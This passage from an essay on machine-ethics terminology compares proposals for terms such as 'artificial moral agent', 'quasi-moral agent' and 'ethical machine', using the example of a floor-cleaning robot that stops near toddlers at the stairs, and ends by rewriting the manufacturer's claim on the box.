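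Radanliev's conclusion that machines are not responsible also follows largely from his definitions, since he makes accountability part of moral agency and defines artificial agency as merely appearing to have goals. Gudmunsen, who thinks an evolved machine could be a moral agent, would want an argument for those definitions. Radanliev doesn't always keep the terms separate. The captions of two of his diagrams refer to "delegated moral agency", a combination that his definitions don't allow for AI systems.

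Radanliev's four terms may not be enough. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, which is the ability of legal persons to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. If a robot cleaner ordered its own replacement brushes, someone would have to decide whether the order created a duty to pay and whose duty it was, a question none of the four terms covers.

Brey suggests the name "quasi-moral agent" for an artificial system that can deliberate morally and that people expect to behave well, but that can't be morally responsible. The term covers machines between Müller's weak and strong senses. Most other machines would be "moral factors", which Brey divides further. For example, a cleaning robot designed to stop near toddlers is an intentional, positive moral factor in their safety, while a toy that happens to block the robot's path is an accidental one.

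Brey's terms are precise, but few people outside philosophy would understand "moral factor" without an explanation. "Quasi-moral agent" is easier to understand, but a company could drop the "quasi-" to make a more impressive claim.

### One adjective for conduct, another for accountability

A simpler proposal would give the two existing terms different meanings. An "artificial ethical agent" would be a system whose behaviour meets a specification, and an "artificial moral agent" would be a machine that could really be answerable for what it did. Engineers could then claim good test results without suggesting that their product could deserve blame.

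Dyrkolbotn and colleagues come close to this rule by choosing "ethical" to avoid suggesting personhood. But they don't reserve "artificial moral agent" for answerable machines. In the same paper, they write about developing "moral machines" and describe Wallach and Allen's work as a path towards artificial moral agents with current technology. Their use of "ethical" also covers more than conformity, since their explicit ethical agents reason about what to do and may sometimes be to blame.

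The rule also conflicts with much of the literature. In Philosophy Now, Moor uses "ethical agent" for everything from machines that merely affect people to full agents such as adult humans. Wandmacher thinks only full agents are ethical agents, so the rule would give "ethical" almost the opposite of the meaning he wants. Vijayaraghavan and Badea write about "implicit AMAs", which can't distinguish good behaviour from bad but are designed to enable moral behaviour. The rule would require calling them artificial ethical agents instead.

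Recent authors haven't moved towards the rule. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) presents a framework for challenging machines' moral decisions, and limits the term AMA to Moor's explicit ethical agents. It explains that AMAs lack some features of a traditional moral agent, who must have a sense of self, be accountable and be able not to do the right thing. Under the rule, these machines would need a different name.

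The rule has only two names for at least three kinds of machine, so it isn't obvious what the new name for explicit agents should be. They do more than conform, because they apply ethical considerations to new situations, but they aren't answerable in the full sense. We could call them "ethical" as well, but then the word would no longer distinguish machines that reason about ethics from machines that just have a sensor.

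Readers would also have to remember which adjective had which meaning, although many people use them as synonyms. A journalist who changed "ethical" to "moral" to avoid repetition would turn a claim about tests into a claim about accountability. The distinction between good conduct and accountability is worth keeping, but explicit phrases such as "passed this test" or "can be held responsible" would be a safer way to express it. Engineers already have some suitable terms, such as "norm violation" in the standard IEEE 7007.

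### Stating assumptions instead of changing words

Another proposal is for researchers to state their assumptions, without redefining the disputed words. It divides machine ethics into a philosophical branch, which studies what machines ought to do and which machines people ought to build, and an engineering branch, which studies what kinds of morality people can implement in a computer. Researchers in each branch may be too used to the habits of their discipline to notice them, and a checklist of ten topics is meant to make these habits visible.

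The answers below are invented, but they show what the cleaner's developers might declare.

| Topic | A possible declaration |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | We don't claim that the cleaner is conscious. |
| Autonomy | It chooses its own routes but not its own goals. |
| Rationality | It compares routes by a score and can't question the score. |
| Normative ethics | Avoiding contact with people takes priority over cleaning. |
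| Metaethics | We treat public expectations as our standard and don't claim that they are objectively correct. |
| Implementation | We wrote the stopping rule, but the cleaner learned to recognise people from examples. |
| Technology | A neural network interprets the camera images, and ordinary code controls the wheels. |
| Research aim | We want to build a cleaner that passes our stair tests. |
| Justification | Families want clean floors without having to supervise a machine all day. |
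| Technological assessment | We can build this now. |

Readers would learn much more from these declarations than from the term "artificial moral agent". They would also see that a philosopher who denies that the cleaner is a moral agent might not disagree with its developers, who don't claim that it is conscious or chooses its own goals.

However, the checklist is too long for a box or a headline, and it relies on developers to be honest. More surprisingly, none of its ten topics is responsibility, so two companies could give identical answers and still disagree about who should pay if the cleaner hurt someone. The list isn't meant to be complete, so the simplest remedy would be to add responsibility as an eleventh topic.

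### The case against strict definitions

Stricter definitions also have drawbacks. If a philosopher argues that no machine can be moral because it lacks consciousness, and that consciousness can't be computed, engineers can't turn this argument into a requirement or a test. Some researchers call such arguments "moral gatekeeping". They fear that philosophers who dominate a joint project may rule out machines without considering what engineers can do, and may even persuade politicians to stop useful research.

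Engineers can make the opposite mistake by reducing a rich moral idea to whatever a computer can calculate. More than half of the implementations in the 2020 survey of ethical machines used duty-based ethics, consequentialism or both. One likely reason is that duties resemble a program's "if this, then do that" instructions, and good consequences resemble a number to maximise. Kindness is harder to program. A developer might choose a theory because it is easy to program, then describe the result as ethical without explaining what the program leaves out.

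The charge of gatekeeping is fair only in some cases. A philosopher who says that the floor cleaner isn't answerable for its conduct doesn't prevent anyone from building or testing it. She would be a gatekeeper if she concluded that engineers shouldn't bother to make it safer because it would never be truly moral. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins come closer to gatekeeping, since they want to stop companies from selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but one of their reasons is that such claims could harm buyers.

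Technical fields often give ordinary words special meanings. In physics, for example, you do no work on a suitcase by holding it still, even if it tires you. In his part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Fabio Fossa accepts a definition of "agent" that covers both humans and thermostats, because it helps people who want to build artificial agents. He suggests that in this context "moral reasoning" could mean the ability to select autonomously between alternatives under constraints that people generally consider moral.

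The comparison with "work" in physics supports Fossa as long as specialists are talking to one another. It is weaker outside that setting because, unlike the physics definition of "work", the ordinary meaning of "moral agent" is closely connected with blame and can affect decisions about who should pay for an accident.

New terms can also become ambiguous. Freire and colleagues use "moral competence" without any claim about responsibility, which is why the term was useful, but they also mention a stronger sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They say that current language models lack moral competence in this stronger sense.

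### Who chooses the norms?

Engineers who want to avoid these disputes can test the cleaner's behaviour without deciding whether it is a moral agent. If it stops in all 600 trials with a doll, its score is the same whether or not it understands why children matter.

Somebody has to decide how close to the stair edge a person can be before a cleaning robot must stop. Stopping at two metres would be safer than stopping at one, but in a small flat the robot might never finish the landing. Engineers can measure how much dirt and risk each distance leaves, but the measurements don't determine how much risk is acceptable for a cleaner floor.

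Dyrkolbotn and colleagues study how machines can fulfil expectations and leave aside how to justify them. That is reasonable if someone else works on the justification. But they also argue that the most important norms are vague and depend on context, so anyone who applies them has to interpret them. An engineer who writes a test for "don't endanger children" by setting a distance and a maximum force has made an ethical choice, even if she didn't mean to.

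Making the machine do nothing in difficult cases doesn't avoid the choice either, because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. If the cleaner freezes at the top of the stairs whenever it is uncertain, it may block a parent running to catch the toddler.

Reiter and colleagues review a dispute about whether this problem is a reason not to build such machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think people will never universally agree on an ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that people also disagree about human moral decisions, so disagreement doesn't show that we shouldn't build AMAs. This is true, but a manufacturer's choice can affect many more people than an individual's. If a company sells 10,000 cleaners, its decision about acceptable risk applies in 10,000 homes.

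Families therefore need a way to challenge that answer. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* discusses this problem and acknowledges that moral decisions are hard to contest because people can appeal to different ethical theories. A company could make this easier by publishing its specification with the reasons for each number, so that a parent who objected to one metre would know what she was arguing against.

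### Rewriting the sentence on the box

The manufacturer could now revise its sentence in several ways.

| Proposal | What the box might say |
|---|---|
| Write "ethical machine" (Tolmeijer and colleagues) | "Our cleaner is an ethical machine that protects toddlers near the stairs." |
| Avoid weak claims about ethics (Müller) | "Our cleaner protects toddlers near the stairs." |
| Ask about practices (Behdadi and Munthe) | "Our cleaner protects toddlers near the stairs. If it hurts someone, we will answer for it." |
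| State the assumptions | The original sentence, with a leaflet that lists the ten declarations |
| Separate kinds of agency (Radanliev) | "You can delegate cleaning to our machine, which protects toddlers near the stairs. You and we remain responsible." |
| Use a new term (Brey) | "Our cleaner is a positive moral factor in protecting toddlers near the stairs." |
| Reserve "ethical" for conduct and "moral" for accountability | "Our cleaner is an artificial ethical agent that protects toddlers near the stairs." |

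The version based on Behdadi and Munthe's approach gives parents the clearest information about responsibility. The one based on Radanliev's terms is riskier, because a manufacturer could use it to suggest that the parents share the blame for a defect.

None of these proposals addresses the word "protect", which all seven versions still use in some form. If all the cleaner does is stop when it detects someone near the edge, it won't catch a toddler who trips, and a parent who believes that it protects him may leave him alone with it. The description "stops when it detects a person near the stairs" would correct this more serious mistake, whatever the manufacturer calls the machine.
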